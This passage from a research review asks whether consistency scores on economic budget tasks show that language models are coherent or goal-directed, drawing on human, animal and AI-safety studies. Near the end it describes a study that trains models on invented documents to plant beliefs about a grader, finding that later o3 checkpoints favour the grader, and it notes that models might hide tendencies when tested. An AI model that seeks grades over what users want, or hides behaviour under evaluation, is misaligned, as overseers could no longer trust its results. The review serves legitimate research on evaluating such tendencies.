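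An agent can also notice that it is losing money and stop. Someone who has paid twice to swap the same two goods back and forth will probably refuse a third time. An agent that looks ahead may refuse the first offer, although philosophers have designed more complicated money pumps for agents with foresight. The low rates of Dutch books within a single conversation suggest that a language model that can see its earlier trades may be similarly hard to exploit. A model that starts a new conversation for each trade could make the same mistake every time, unless the surrounding software gives it a record of the earlier trades.

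An agent also doesn't have to act on the answers it gives. A model that states a probability of 0.6 may refuse to bet at that price. The same problem arises with people, and researchers often judge a method of asking about beliefs by how well the answers predict actions, according to *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026). The forecasts that Andrews and Sarkar collected were not tradable, so the profits they report measure incoherence rather than money earned.

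Randomness makes a model's choices harder to predict, but it also lets a trader collect fees by swapping the same two goods back and forth. Suppose a model prefers A to B and picks A 80 percent of the time, choosing independently at each offer. A trader repeatedly offers to swap whichever good the model holds for the other, for a fee of 1 cent, which is too small to affect the choice. The model accepts 20 percent of the time when it holds A and 80 percent of the time when it holds B. In the long run it holds A 80 percent of the time, so it accepts 32 percent of all offers (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8). A hundred offers therefore cost it about 32 cents, and it still ends up with either A or B. The trader can do this without finding a cycle in the model's preferences. At temperature 0, the same model would pay at most once, to swap B for A, and would then keep A.

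A direct test of exploitability would measure the losses from actual trades. Researchers could give a model an account, let a trading program practice on a copy of the model, and then have the program make offers to the original. They could compare how much the account loses when the model keeps a record of its trades with how much it loses when every offer starts a new conversation. Charging realistic fees would show which violations are large enough to matter. The program should also be free to reword its offers, as a real seller would be.

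## Whether consistency on one task predicts consistency on others

People's efficiency scores on a laboratory budget task are moderately related to their scores on similar laboratory tasks, but unrelated to their scores on real purchases. Nobody appears to have compared efficiency scores across several kinds of task for a large set of language models. The closest studies use other measures of consistency, and their results conflict on how far consistency on one task extends to others.

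### The same people in the laboratory and the supermarket

Chen and colleagues compared the two settings in a 2025 study of supermarket shoppers. (A different Chen led the 2023 experiment on GPT-3.5, but three researchers worked on both studies.) The 2025 study used records from a chain of more than 400 supermarkets in southern China, covering 6,144 customers who had bought both meat and vegetables in each of 24 consecutive months. Each month counted as one budget task, with meat and vegetables as the two goods. 1,055 of them also completed a 22-choice version of the investment task.

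| | Investment choices | Supermarket purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Average efficiency score | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| People without a GARP violation | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| Average score of simulated random choices | 0.635 | 0.847 |

The two averages were almost the same, but the rank correlation between a person's two scores was −0.011. The correlations for the Houtman-Maks, money pump and minimum cost indices were between −0.007 and 0.050. Most people did fairly well in both the experiment and their shopping, but their scores in the experiment didn't predict who would shop more consistently than average.

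The supermarket test was also easier to pass, because random choices scored 0.847 there. Chen and colleagues therefore shuffled each person's spending shares across tasks thousands of times and checked whether the real choices scored higher than at least 95 percent of the shuffled ones. The real choices met this standard for 77 percent of people in the experiment but only 23 percent in the supermarket.

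Chen and colleagues gave 302 other customers three laboratory tasks to find out whether the goods or the setting explained the lack of correlation. The tasks were the investment task, a task about sharing money with another participant, and a task about buying ham and tomatoes.

| Pair of tasks | Correlation between efficiency scores |
|---|---|
| Risk and social | 0.412 |
| Risk and food | 0.305 |
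| Social and food | 0.254 |

Consistency therefore carried over to some extent between laboratory tasks, even when the goods changed. But most of these customers did not shop often enough for a reliable supermarket score, so the study lacks the most useful comparison, which is between the same people's food choices in the laboratory and in the supermarket.

Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may consist of several skills. They compare it to intelligence, where psychologists distinguish the ability to solve unfamiliar problems from accumulated knowledge. Some of their results fit this idea. People who shopped more often had higher supermarket scores but not significantly higher laboratory scores. In the laboratory, scores rose from 0.967 in the first half of the investment task to 0.981 in the second, which suggests that people were still learning how to approach it.

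The correlations among the laboratory tasks may also come from shared habits. When the two prices were similar, about a quarter of participants consistently chose options near the middle. Of those who did this in the risk task, 45 percent also did it in the social task, compared with 20 percent of the others. Chen and colleagues think the tasks' similar screens are a more likely cause of such similarities than a link between risk and social preferences. The budget tasks for language models also share a format, and GPT-3.5 divided its points in much the same way in all four domains. Its four high scores may therefore be closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

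### How much a single score can predict

A noisy score cannot correlate strongly with anything, so a low correlation between scores on two tasks does not prove that the tasks require different skills. *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* (Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues, 2022) measured how noisy efficiency scores are. Participants shared money with their best friend at varying exchange rates, using a diagram, a slider or a list of options. In the larger of the two initial studies, 148 people made 40 choices with each display and then repeated all of them.

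The results are intraclass correlations, which estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between people. By the standard Nitsch and colleagues used, values below 0.5 are poor and those above 0.75 are good.

| Comparison | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Same display, repeated in the same session | 0.434 to 0.515 |
| Diagram only, repeated five months later (97 people) | 0.511 |
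| Different displays in the same session | 0.372 to 0.408 |

In an earlier study with 53 people and 20 choices per score, agreement between displays was only 0.071 in the first round and 0.356 in the second. For comparison, *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives common benchmarks of 0.5 for two measures of the same trait and 0.8 for a repeated test.

The scores seem to be unreliable mainly because most people score close to 1, which leaves few real differences to detect. Careless mistakes seem a less likely cause, since neither the scores nor their reliability improved when Nitsch and colleagues let people revise some of their choices. A person's earlier score predicted their next one about half as well as assuming the average for everyone.

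These figures help to interpret the supermarket result. If one skill determined both scores, the expected correlation between them would be about

√(r₁ × r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores. The laboratory figure is about 0.5. For the supermarket, Chen and colleagues correlated people's scores from different two-year periods and found values between 0.112 and 0.186, or about 0.15. The formula then gives √(0.5 × 0.15), or 0.27. With 1,055 people, the margin of error around the observed −0.011 is only about 0.06, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the missing correlation.

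The same formula suggests that scores on different laboratory tasks are more closely related than the observed correlations indicate. If each score has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation of 0.412 between the risk and social tasks implies an underlying correlation of about 0.82. The underlying correlation would be about 0.61 for risk and food, and 0.51 for social and food. These are rough estimates, because the reliabilities come from different people and slightly different tasks.

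Laboratory scores also appear to be related to life outside the laboratory. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues gave budget tasks to a broad sample of the population and found that people with higher scores tended to have more household wealth. The link remained when they accounted for people's circumstances, preferences and beliefs. The average score was 0.881. Nitsch and colleagues compared scores from two halves of the test and found an intraclass correlation of 0.503.

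The wealth result and the supermarket result can both be right, because a person's score could be related to their wealth without predicting how consistently they buy meat and vegetables. A noisy score can still correlate with an outcome across a large sample. Wealth also depends on years of saving and investing, which may have more in common with an investment task than grocery shopping does. Or some other ability, such as skill with numbers, could raise both wealth and scores.

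### Forced choices between states of the world

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the consistency of language models on a much wider range of subjects than budget tasks cover. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and had 23 models choose between two at a time. They asked about each pair in both orders and sampled each answer independently.

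They then fitted a random utility model to the choices. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the formula fits well, a single list of utilities can account for the choices.

Mazeika and colleagues also estimated how often a model's choices among three outcomes would form a cycle. Random choice would produce a cycle one time in four. The rate fell as models became more capable, and was below 1 percent for the largest models. More capable models also had clearer preferences. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

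Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that a utility function fitted to a fixed set of choices may not predict new ones. They tested this by making some of the same outcomes better or worse:

1. They took an outcome from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse versions and three better ones. For an outcome about a generator, for example, the versions might range from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one.
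2. They had GPT-5.5 check the order of the seven versions, and kept 100 such sets.
3. They had each model compare every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each, with the options in one order half the time and reversed the other half.
4. For each set and each comparison outcome, they checked whether the model chose the better versions at least as often as the worse ones. A single drop anywhere in the series of seven counted as a failure.

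The table shows the share of series without a drop for the six models that they tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The 16 model configurations averaged 59.5 percent. Reasoning helped every model in the table except GLM-4.5. When models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97 percent of the time on average, so the failures did not come from misunderstanding which version was better.

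The two studies agree that models' choices have a general order. In about 95 percent of the sets in the later study, knowing how good a version was helped predict choices the researchers had held back. The studies disagree on two other points.

Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence rose with scale across 23 models, while Ajayi and colleagues found no steady increase. GPT-5.4 mini did better than the full-size GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and the small Llama-3.1-8B, at 60.0 percent, did slightly better than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues note that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

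The other question is whether the choices are orderly enough to count as coherent. The later test is much stricter, because a series has six steps and a single drop fails it. If drops happened independently, a pass rate of 59.5 percent would mean a drop at only about 8 percent of steps. A drop can also occur without a cycle. Suppose a model chooses a decent generator over a third outcome 90 percent of the time, and an excellent generator over that outcome 85 percent of the time. This fails the test, but the model still usually prefers both generators to the third outcome.

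Choices that fit the utility formula of Mazeika and colleagues perfectly can also fail the later test. Suppose the comparison outcome has an average utility of 0 and a variance of 0.5. The original version has an average of 1 and the same variance, so the model chooses it 84 percent of the time. A better version has a higher average, 1.2, but also a higher variance, 1.75, so the model chooses it only 79 percent of the time. The failures that Ajayi and colleagues found therefore don't contradict the finding that cycles are rare.

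A model can also pass without responding to the versions at all. If it always prefers the comparison outcome, its win rate is zero for all seven versions and never drops. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but its win rates changed little from one version to the next, and it had the smallest share of series with a statistically significant upward trend (58 percent). Its lead may partly reflect weak responses to the differences between versions. Calculating both studies' measures for the same models would show whether the disagreement about scale comes from the measures or from the choice of models.

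Pass rates also varied by subject. Models without reasoning averaged 68 percent on outcomes about life and species but 38 percent on personal freedom. With reasoning, the averages were 89 and 39 percent. The size of the gap is uncertain because the test had only four sets of versions about life and species and three about personal freedom. Still, the results suggest that consistency on one subject may not carry over to another, even in the same format.

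### Whether decisions match stated probabilities

Andrews notes that a model could have consistent preferences and consistent beliefs but fail to combine them, so its decisions may still be inconsistent. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' stated probabilities could explain their decisions in four medical diagnosis tasks. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same information and had it diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

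If a stated probability includes all the information the model has about the patient, then adding the model's decision to that probability should not improve predictions of the patient's real condition. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis of no improvement for every combination of model and task. The table shows the size of the improvement.

| Model | Average reduction in prediction error |
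|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% |

The models' decisions therefore contained some information that their stated probabilities left out, though little for the stronger models. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions moved in a sensible direction as the stated probability rose. The decisions clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations of model and task, and the only clear violation was Llama's.

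Another test checked whether the probabilities were consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives a probability of diabetes of 0.3 for patients who exercise and 0.5 for those who do not, and gives a patient equal chances of being in either group. It should then give 0.4 when the prompt doesn't say whether the patient exercises. The models usually broke this rule by much more than a simple statistical model trained on the real frequencies did. Consistency on the decision tests was a poor predictor of consistency on this one, although with only four model configurations, the study could not measure the relationship precisely.

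Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found more agreement between tasks. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They inferred a single number for a model's degree of belief from some of its answers about each case, then used that number to predict its other answers.

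The predictions ranked 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases correctly for the most capable models and did much worse for weaker ones. For the most capable models, they also stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted their formula in two areas and applied it in the third. This is the best evidence that consistency in capable models extends across subjects. But the prompts in that last test specified what the model should aim for, such as a probability threshold or the payoffs of a bet. The results therefore show that capable models apply a stated rule consistently to their own estimates, which is different from having stable preferences of their own.

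*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) fitted simple formulas to models' choices between options with several attributes, and the formulas predicted new choices of the same kind well. The paper describes this pattern as local to the decision setting and does not infer that models have beliefs in general.

### What a matched test would need

Evidence from people suggests that consistency on a two-good budget task partly predicts consistency on other budget tasks in the same format. The few results for language models fit this pattern, since Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest scores of four models in both the risk and social domains. A budget score is much weaker evidence about consistency on tasks with a different format, and it can't rank strong models that all score 1. Nitsch and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in people.

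A better answer would require testing the same models on several tasks, such as dividing budgets, choosing between outcomes, pricing gambles and making purchases in separate conversations. The design would have to deal with several problems:

- **Format and subject.** Some tasks should use the same goods in a different format, and others the same format with different goods. The supermarket study could not separate these.
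- **Noise.** Models should repeat each task with new prices or options. Otherwise, a low correlation could mean either that consistency doesn't carry over or that the scores are unreliable.
- **Scores near the maximum.** The tasks must be hard enough for strong models to get different scores. Researchers should also compare each score with random choice on the same task.
- **Number of models.** Detecting a correlation of 0.4 with 80 percent probability takes about 47 independent models, and a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85. Versions from the same developer are not independent, so the real numbers would be higher. With four models, two unrelated rankings would match exactly one time in 24.
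- **General capability.** A model that is better at arithmetic and at following instructions may do better on every task. Researchers should check whether the budget score predicts anything that an ordinary capability benchmark does not.

Users still could not judge from correlations alone how far to trust a particular model, so researchers should also report how often models with near-perfect budget scores do badly on each of the other tasks.

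When two tasks involve the same goods, a combined score like the one in the test across wordings would show whether a model's preferences differ between them. Chen and colleagues calculated one for purchases that shoppers made at meal times and at other times. The combined score was on average 0.035 below the lower of the two separate scores, compared with 0.030 when they divided the same purchases at random. The difference is small but statistically significant, so the shoppers' preferences seem to have depended slightly on the time of day.

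## Whether a high score is evidence of goal-directedness

A high efficiency score is at best weak evidence that a language model is goal-directed, meaning that, across varied situations, it tends to choose actions because they bring about some outcome. A competent system with a goal would probably do well on a budget task, but so would a system that applies a fixed rule to the numbers in the prompt. The idea that consistency might still be a sign of goals comes from AI safety research, where people have long debated what avoiding money pumps and other waste implies.

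### From avoiding waste to having a utility function

The best-known argument is in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its main concept is the dominated strategy, a course of action that is worse for the agent in some way, and better in none, than another it could have taken.

In one example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, and then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she would have done better not to trade. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples to her, and her second only if it is worth at most 2, so no single exchange rate can explain both.

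Another example is closer to a budget task. A hospital administrator has $100 million and a long list of ways to save lives at different costs. If he saves as many lives as the money allows, he will act as if he had set a single price per life, funding options that cost less than that per life and rejecting those that cost more. (Options too large for the remaining money can be exceptions.) If no price fits his decisions, he could save more lives by moving money from one option to another. Yudkowsky stresses that acting this way does not show that the administrator has a price in mind. If he funds everything under $500,000 per life and nothing over $600,000, and the list has nothing in between, prices of $510,000 and $590,000 fit his decisions equally well.

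This yields a prediction about AI if we assume that developers train systems to achieve outcomes. A system that trades in circles achieves less with the same resources, so training should gradually remove that behavior. Systems that are better at achieving outcomes should then also be more consistent, and rising efficiency scores could indicate that developers are building stronger optimizers. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had fewer cycles in their choices, which fits this prediction. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, an overview of the debate, finds it plausible that coherence and goal-directedness rise together, even though coherence does not logically require goals.

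All of this reasoning goes from goals to consistency. Inferring goals from a high score goes the other way, and is justified only if systems without goals would usually be less consistent.

### Any behavior maximizes something

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that maximizing a utility function is no achievement, because every possible behavior does it. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action, and define

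U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The system gets a utility of 1 at every step by doing what it was going to do anyway, and it would get less by doing anything else. A robot that only twitches maximizes a function of this kind. So if we know only that a system maximizes some utility function, we can't predict that it will gather resources, resist being shut down or pursue anything else. Shah does not claim that AI systems will lack goals. People may well build goal-directed systems on purpose, but that is a separate argument from the mathematics of coherence.

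The same freedom weakens money pump arguments. Grace (2021) gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. They are back where they started with less money, but nobody has exploited them if they wanted to spend time in Paris. A circle of trades is a loss only if we assume that the agent cares only about what it holds at the end.

Grace nevertheless thinks coherence can be informative without ruling out any behavior, as long as it makes some behavior more likely. Ronny Fernandez makes a related point in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He accepts that Shah's argument is sound, but thinks that when it is useful to model a system as a utility maximizer, its behavior will seem goal-directed. The twitching robot's utility function isn't useful in this sense, because nobody could write it down without already knowing what the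 robot will do. By contrast, someone who knows that a chess program is trying to win can predict many of its moves in positions they have never seen.

These replies work only if some utility functions are ruled out. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that every measure of goal-directedness needs a way to exclude functions that merely fit a system's own behavior. One option is to define utility over the results of the system's actions, not over the actions themselves. Another is to penalize complicated functions.

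### Why a budget task can fail, and what it leaves out

A budget task already has such a limit, because in Afriat's theorem utility depends only on the bundle, and there must always be a slightly better bundle nearby. The agent from the beginning buys (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 2) at prices (2, 1). Shah's method explains both purchases with a function that gives 1 to buying (2, 4) at the first prices and 1 to buying (4, 2) at the second. Afriat's theorem does not allow this function, because its value depends on the prices and not only on the bundle. The agent still violates GARP and scores 0.8. Agents can therefore fail the test despite Shah's objection, and nearly all agents that choose at random do.

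A utility function over bundles covers very little of what a goal might involve. It describes how an agent trades off a few quantities that someone else offers. A language model also never receives the bundle it chooses, so the bundle is hardly an outcome for the model.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that under their measure, a system has no goal-directedness toward anything it cannot affect. They also say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs would not be very insightful. With a flexible enough utility function, any system that always gives the same answer to the same prompt would get the highest possible result, however strange its answers. GARP avoids that problem by restricting the utility function, but in a budget task the model still affects only its own text.

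These tasks don't involve most of the behavior that leads us to describe a system as pursuing a goal. Nothing the model buys has consequences in the world. It never has to plan, because each task is complete in one step and unspent points don't carry over. Even the choice between money today and money in a month takes a single answer. A system pursuing a goal should look for another route when the first one fails, but a budget task lists every option in advance and all of them work. The model also acts only because it is instructed to. Some prompts even supply the goal, such as the instruction by Wang and colleagues to maximize the payoff, so they cannot show whether the model would pursue anything on its own.

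Psychologists have to separate goal-directed behavior from habit in people and animals. According to *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025), the main difference is that habits are relatively insensitive to the outcome's value. One way to tell them apart is devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and then the researcher makes the food unappealing. If the rat keeps pressing as before, it is probably acting from habit.

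A budget task could include something similar, such as a note that dollars from asset A can no longer be spent. A model that divides its points by rate of return would keep buying A. A model that stopped buying A might only be following the prompt, so this test would be better at detecting a fixed rule than at proving that a model has a goal.

### Whether agents without a utility function must lose

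The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step in the argument. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he examines the theorems people cite for the claim that agents must either maximize expected utility or risk following dominated strategies, and concludes that none of them establishes it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance, shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms, but it doesn't address exploitation. Dutch book theorems do address exploitation, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

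Thornley considers completeness the most doubtful axiom. It requires that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference if the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps cannot be an expected utility maximizer.

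Philosophers have proposed a money pump against these agents. Suppose an agent can either take A or move on to a choice between B and A−, a slightly worse version of A. It has a gap between B and each version of A. It may pass up A, since it doesn't prefer A to B, and then take A−, since it doesn't prefer B to A−. It would then have A− when it could have had A.

Thornley replies that the agent doesn't have to do this. It can follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down, in which case it would take B. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and it knows which trades are coming and looks ahead, the policy protects it from every money pump of this kind without requiring it to act against a preference.

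A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the disputed claim more precisely and proves that it is false in general. Part of the disagreement is about what "coherence theorem" means. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Coherence theorems* also uses the term for results that map consistent decisions onto a mathematical structure. Afriat's theorem would qualify in that sense, and Thornley's criticism doesn't affect it.

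His argument does affect what a score can show about an agent. Suppose an agent prefers one bundle to another only if it has more of one good and no less of the other. It has gaps between all the bundles on a budget line, so it could make the two purchases that score 0.8 without acting against any preference. If it keeps what it buys, it ends up with 6 units of each good, but it could have had 8 of each by buying (6, 2) in the first task and (2, 6) in the second. Thornley's policy would have prevented this loss, because the agent bought (4, 2) in the second task after turning down (6, 2), which is better, in the first. A model that starts a new conversation for each task can't follow the policy, though, because it has no record of what it turned down.

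The same agent could also score exactly 1 by splitting its budget evenly whenever it has no preference. So an agent can score low even though it wants more of everything, and one with almost no preferences between the bundles on offer can get a perfect score.

### Children, animals and economists

Economists have given similar tests to participants who much more clearly have goals. In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001) had schoolchildren and undergraduates in Oregon pick one combination of potato chips and fruit juice from each of 11 lists. Each list had three to seven combinations and was based on a different budget. Participants could revise their choices, and at the end each received the combination they had picked from one of the lists.

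| Group | Average number of GARP violations | Average efficiency score | Share without violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders, about 7 years old | 4.3 | 0.93 | 26% |
| Sixth graders, about 11 years old | 2.1 | 0.96 | 62% |
| Undergraduates | 2.0 | 0.94 | 65% |
| Random draws from participants' choices | 8.3 | 0.75 | 2% |

The 7-year-olds, 11-year-olds and undergraduates all did far better than chance. Consistency improved between ages 7 and 11 but not significantly after that, although undergraduates are surely better than 11-year-olds at planning and pursuing long-term goals. Most of the 7-year-olds violated GARP, but it would be odd to conclude that they did not want the chips. Harbaugh and colleagues warn against reading the results as the share of children who can choose rationally, because a harder test could give different numbers.

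Harbaugh and colleagues cite an experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller in which 9 percent of 142 students violated GARP when they divided money with another person. In an experiment by Reinhard Sippel with eight goods and ten budgets, 24 of 42 students (57 percent) violated it.

Rats and pigeons have taken a simpler version of this test. In experiments that the economist John Kagel and colleagues summarized in 1995, the animals "bought" food by pressing levers. The number of presses was their budget, and the amount of food per press set the price. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the price of one food and adjusted the budget so that the animal could still afford exactly what it had been eating. A consistent animal should not buy more of the food that became more expensive, and 87 percent of the rats and 81 percent of the pigeons bought less of it. This is much weaker evidence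 than a pass on 25 budgets. If the old purchases lie halfway along the new budget line, an animal that picks a random point on the line will buy less of the more expensive food half the time.

Unlike a language model, these animals got something from their choices, and a hungry rat's desire for food explains its lever presses well. But many other kinds of behavior, such as searching for food and learning new ways to reach it, already show that rats want it. The lever experiment adds information about how they trade one food against another.

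Harbaugh and colleagues first planned to use economics faculty and graduate students as their standard for adults. Most of these participants chose only chips or only juice on each list because they knew from the theory that this would satisfy GARP. They later explained that they cared more about avoiding embarrassing violations than about getting the snacks they preferred. Their choices served the goal of passing the test and reveal little about how much they like juice. A language model trained on text about GARP could do the same.

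### How far a perfect score should move the odds

The earlier comparison of models with and without stable preferences works for goals too. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(pass | goal-directed) / P(pass | not goal-directed),

where "pass" means that a run of 25 choices satisfies GARP. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way.

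Whether a high score is evidence of goal-directedness depends almost entirely on how a system without goals would score. Suppose we think, before the test, that a model has a 20 percent chance of being goal-directed, and that 90 percent of goal-directed models would pass. If all other models chose at random, about 0.1 percent of them would pass on the budgets of Chen and colleagues. A goal-directed model would then be about 900 times as likely to pass as one without goals, and a pass would raise the probability that the model is goal-directed from 20 percent to more than 99 percent.

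Random choice is an unrealistic alternative for a language model, however. As a more plausible guess, suppose that four in five models without goals apply a simple rule or do the arithmetic, and that these pass 90 percent of the time. The rest choose erratically and pass 5 percent of the time. Then

P(pass | not goal-directed) = 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73,

and the ratio is 0.90 / 0.73, or about 1.23. A pass now raises the probability from 20 percent to about 24 percent.

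On the same assumptions, a failure would be more informative than a pass. Goal-directed models would fail 10 percent of the time and other models 27 percent, so a failure would lower the probability from 20 percent to about 8 percent. But this assumes that goal-directed models rarely fail, which is a guess. If only 60 percent of them passed, which is close to the figures for the older children and the undergraduates, the likelihood ratio for a pass would be about 0.82. A perfect score would then be slight evidence against goal-directedness, because a system that weighs two goods against each other can make small mistakes that a system following a formula would not make.

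All of these numbers except the 0.1 percent are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Economists call the underlying difficulty an identification problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes identification as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from alternatives that would produce the same observations. On the standard budget tasks, a system that wants dollars and a system that applies a formula to the rates can give identical answers, so no statistic computed from those answers can tell the two systems apart. The prediction that scores will rise as optimizers get stronger has the same problem, because better arithmetic would also raise scores.

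Andrews describes most existing work on the rationality of language models as diagnostic, meaning it documents whether particular properties are present. He does not offer consistency as a test for goals. Gans and Holden (2026) ask a broader question in the title of a November working paper, *Are Revealed Preferences All You Need for AI Alignment?* Preferences revealed by budget tasks alone cannot be enough, because the same choices fit many objectives that would lead to different behavior outside those tasks.

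### More direct measures

Other tests measure goal-directedness more directly. MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it acts at random. For a single decision, their model of an agent with a goal uses the same softmax formula as token sampling, with the expected utility of each action in place of a token's score. They choose the amount of randomness that best predicts the system's behavior. The measure is the average logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the system's actual choices, minus the same average for random choice.

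In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80 percent of the time. The best model also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the measure is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would get 0.69, the highest possible value with two actions, and one that moved at random would get 0.

The measure also accounts for how easy a goal is to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues tested it in a small simulated grid where an agent had to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the goal area, the measured goal-directedness toward it fell, even though the agent's behavior was optimal each time. When many ways of acting achieve a goal, achieving it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The same reasoning applies to GARP, which many simple rules satisfy.

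To use this method, researchers must decide which outcomes to consider and be able to try out different behaviors in the system's environment. A system can look goal-directed in one set of situations and not in another. MacDermott and colleagues ran only small experiments, and none on a language model.

Everitt and colleagues did test language models. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

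(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance).

Suppose a model would build a tower 15 cm high on average if it chose at random, could build one 17 cm high with its abilities, and actually builds one 16.5 cm high. It achieves 1.5 cm of the possible 2 cm gain over random choice, so its result is 0.75. A weak model can still get 1 if it does the best it can.

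The tasks used three to five simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower, but each measurement of a block's height had a random error of about 10 percent. The model could repeat measurements to get a better estimate. Everitt and colleagues also had the model estimate the height of a single block, to see how accurately it could measure when that was its only task. They then simulated how tall a tower it would have built if it had measured that accurately.

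The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since replaced by newer ones. None appeared to be fully goal-directed on every task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step of a larger task. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only a little.

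One of the eight models was the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which averaged 1.000 on the risk budget task of Wang and colleagues. It chose between hypothetical assets with perfect consistency but did not fully use its abilities to build a tower. One model is not enough to estimate a correlation, but it shows that a perfect score doesn't guarantee full goal-directedness, even when a prompt states the goal.

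The block tasks include consequences, planning and, in some versions, obstacles such as random changes to the model's actions. But the tasks give the model its goal, so they can't show what it would pursue if its instructions left room for something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests for one possible goal, getting a high grade in training, by changing what a model believes the grader rewards and checking whether its behavior changes too.

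Suppose researchers convince a model that the grader prefers one style of computer code, and the model starts using that style. It might be doing so to get a higher grade, or because it has learned to expect that users like the style too. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers have to teach the model that the grader favors one thing and the users or developers want another. They do this by training it further on invented documents that present these claims as fact, so the prompt in the final test doesn't have to mention them.

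Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. This is better evidence of a goal than any efficiency score, because a model that only applied a fixed rule to the prompt would have no reason to change its answer when its beliefs about the grader changed. The researchers note that the approach could also detect other tendencies models might hide if they knew they were being tested.

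Revealed preference methods can also estimate the tradeoffs a model acts on. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask a model how likely different possibilities are and what it would decide, then estimate which penalties for each kind of mistake would best explain its decisions. For example, if a model often treats patients it thinks are probably healthy, it is acting as if missing an illness were much worse than treating someone unnecessarily. This estimate can reveal a bad tradeoff even when the model's efficiency score is perfect. But like the administrator's price per life, it describes how the model acts, and the model may not represent any such penalties internally.

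A budget task could come closer to testing for goals if the purchases served a purpose. Suppose a model has 100 points to spend on measuring blocks and on attempts to build a tower, and only the tower's height counts. The researchers could make the measurements less accurate without telling the model or changing any price. A model that divides its points by a formula would spend them as before and keep its efficiency score of 1, whereas one trying to build the tallest tower should notice that its measurements are inconsistent and change its spending.
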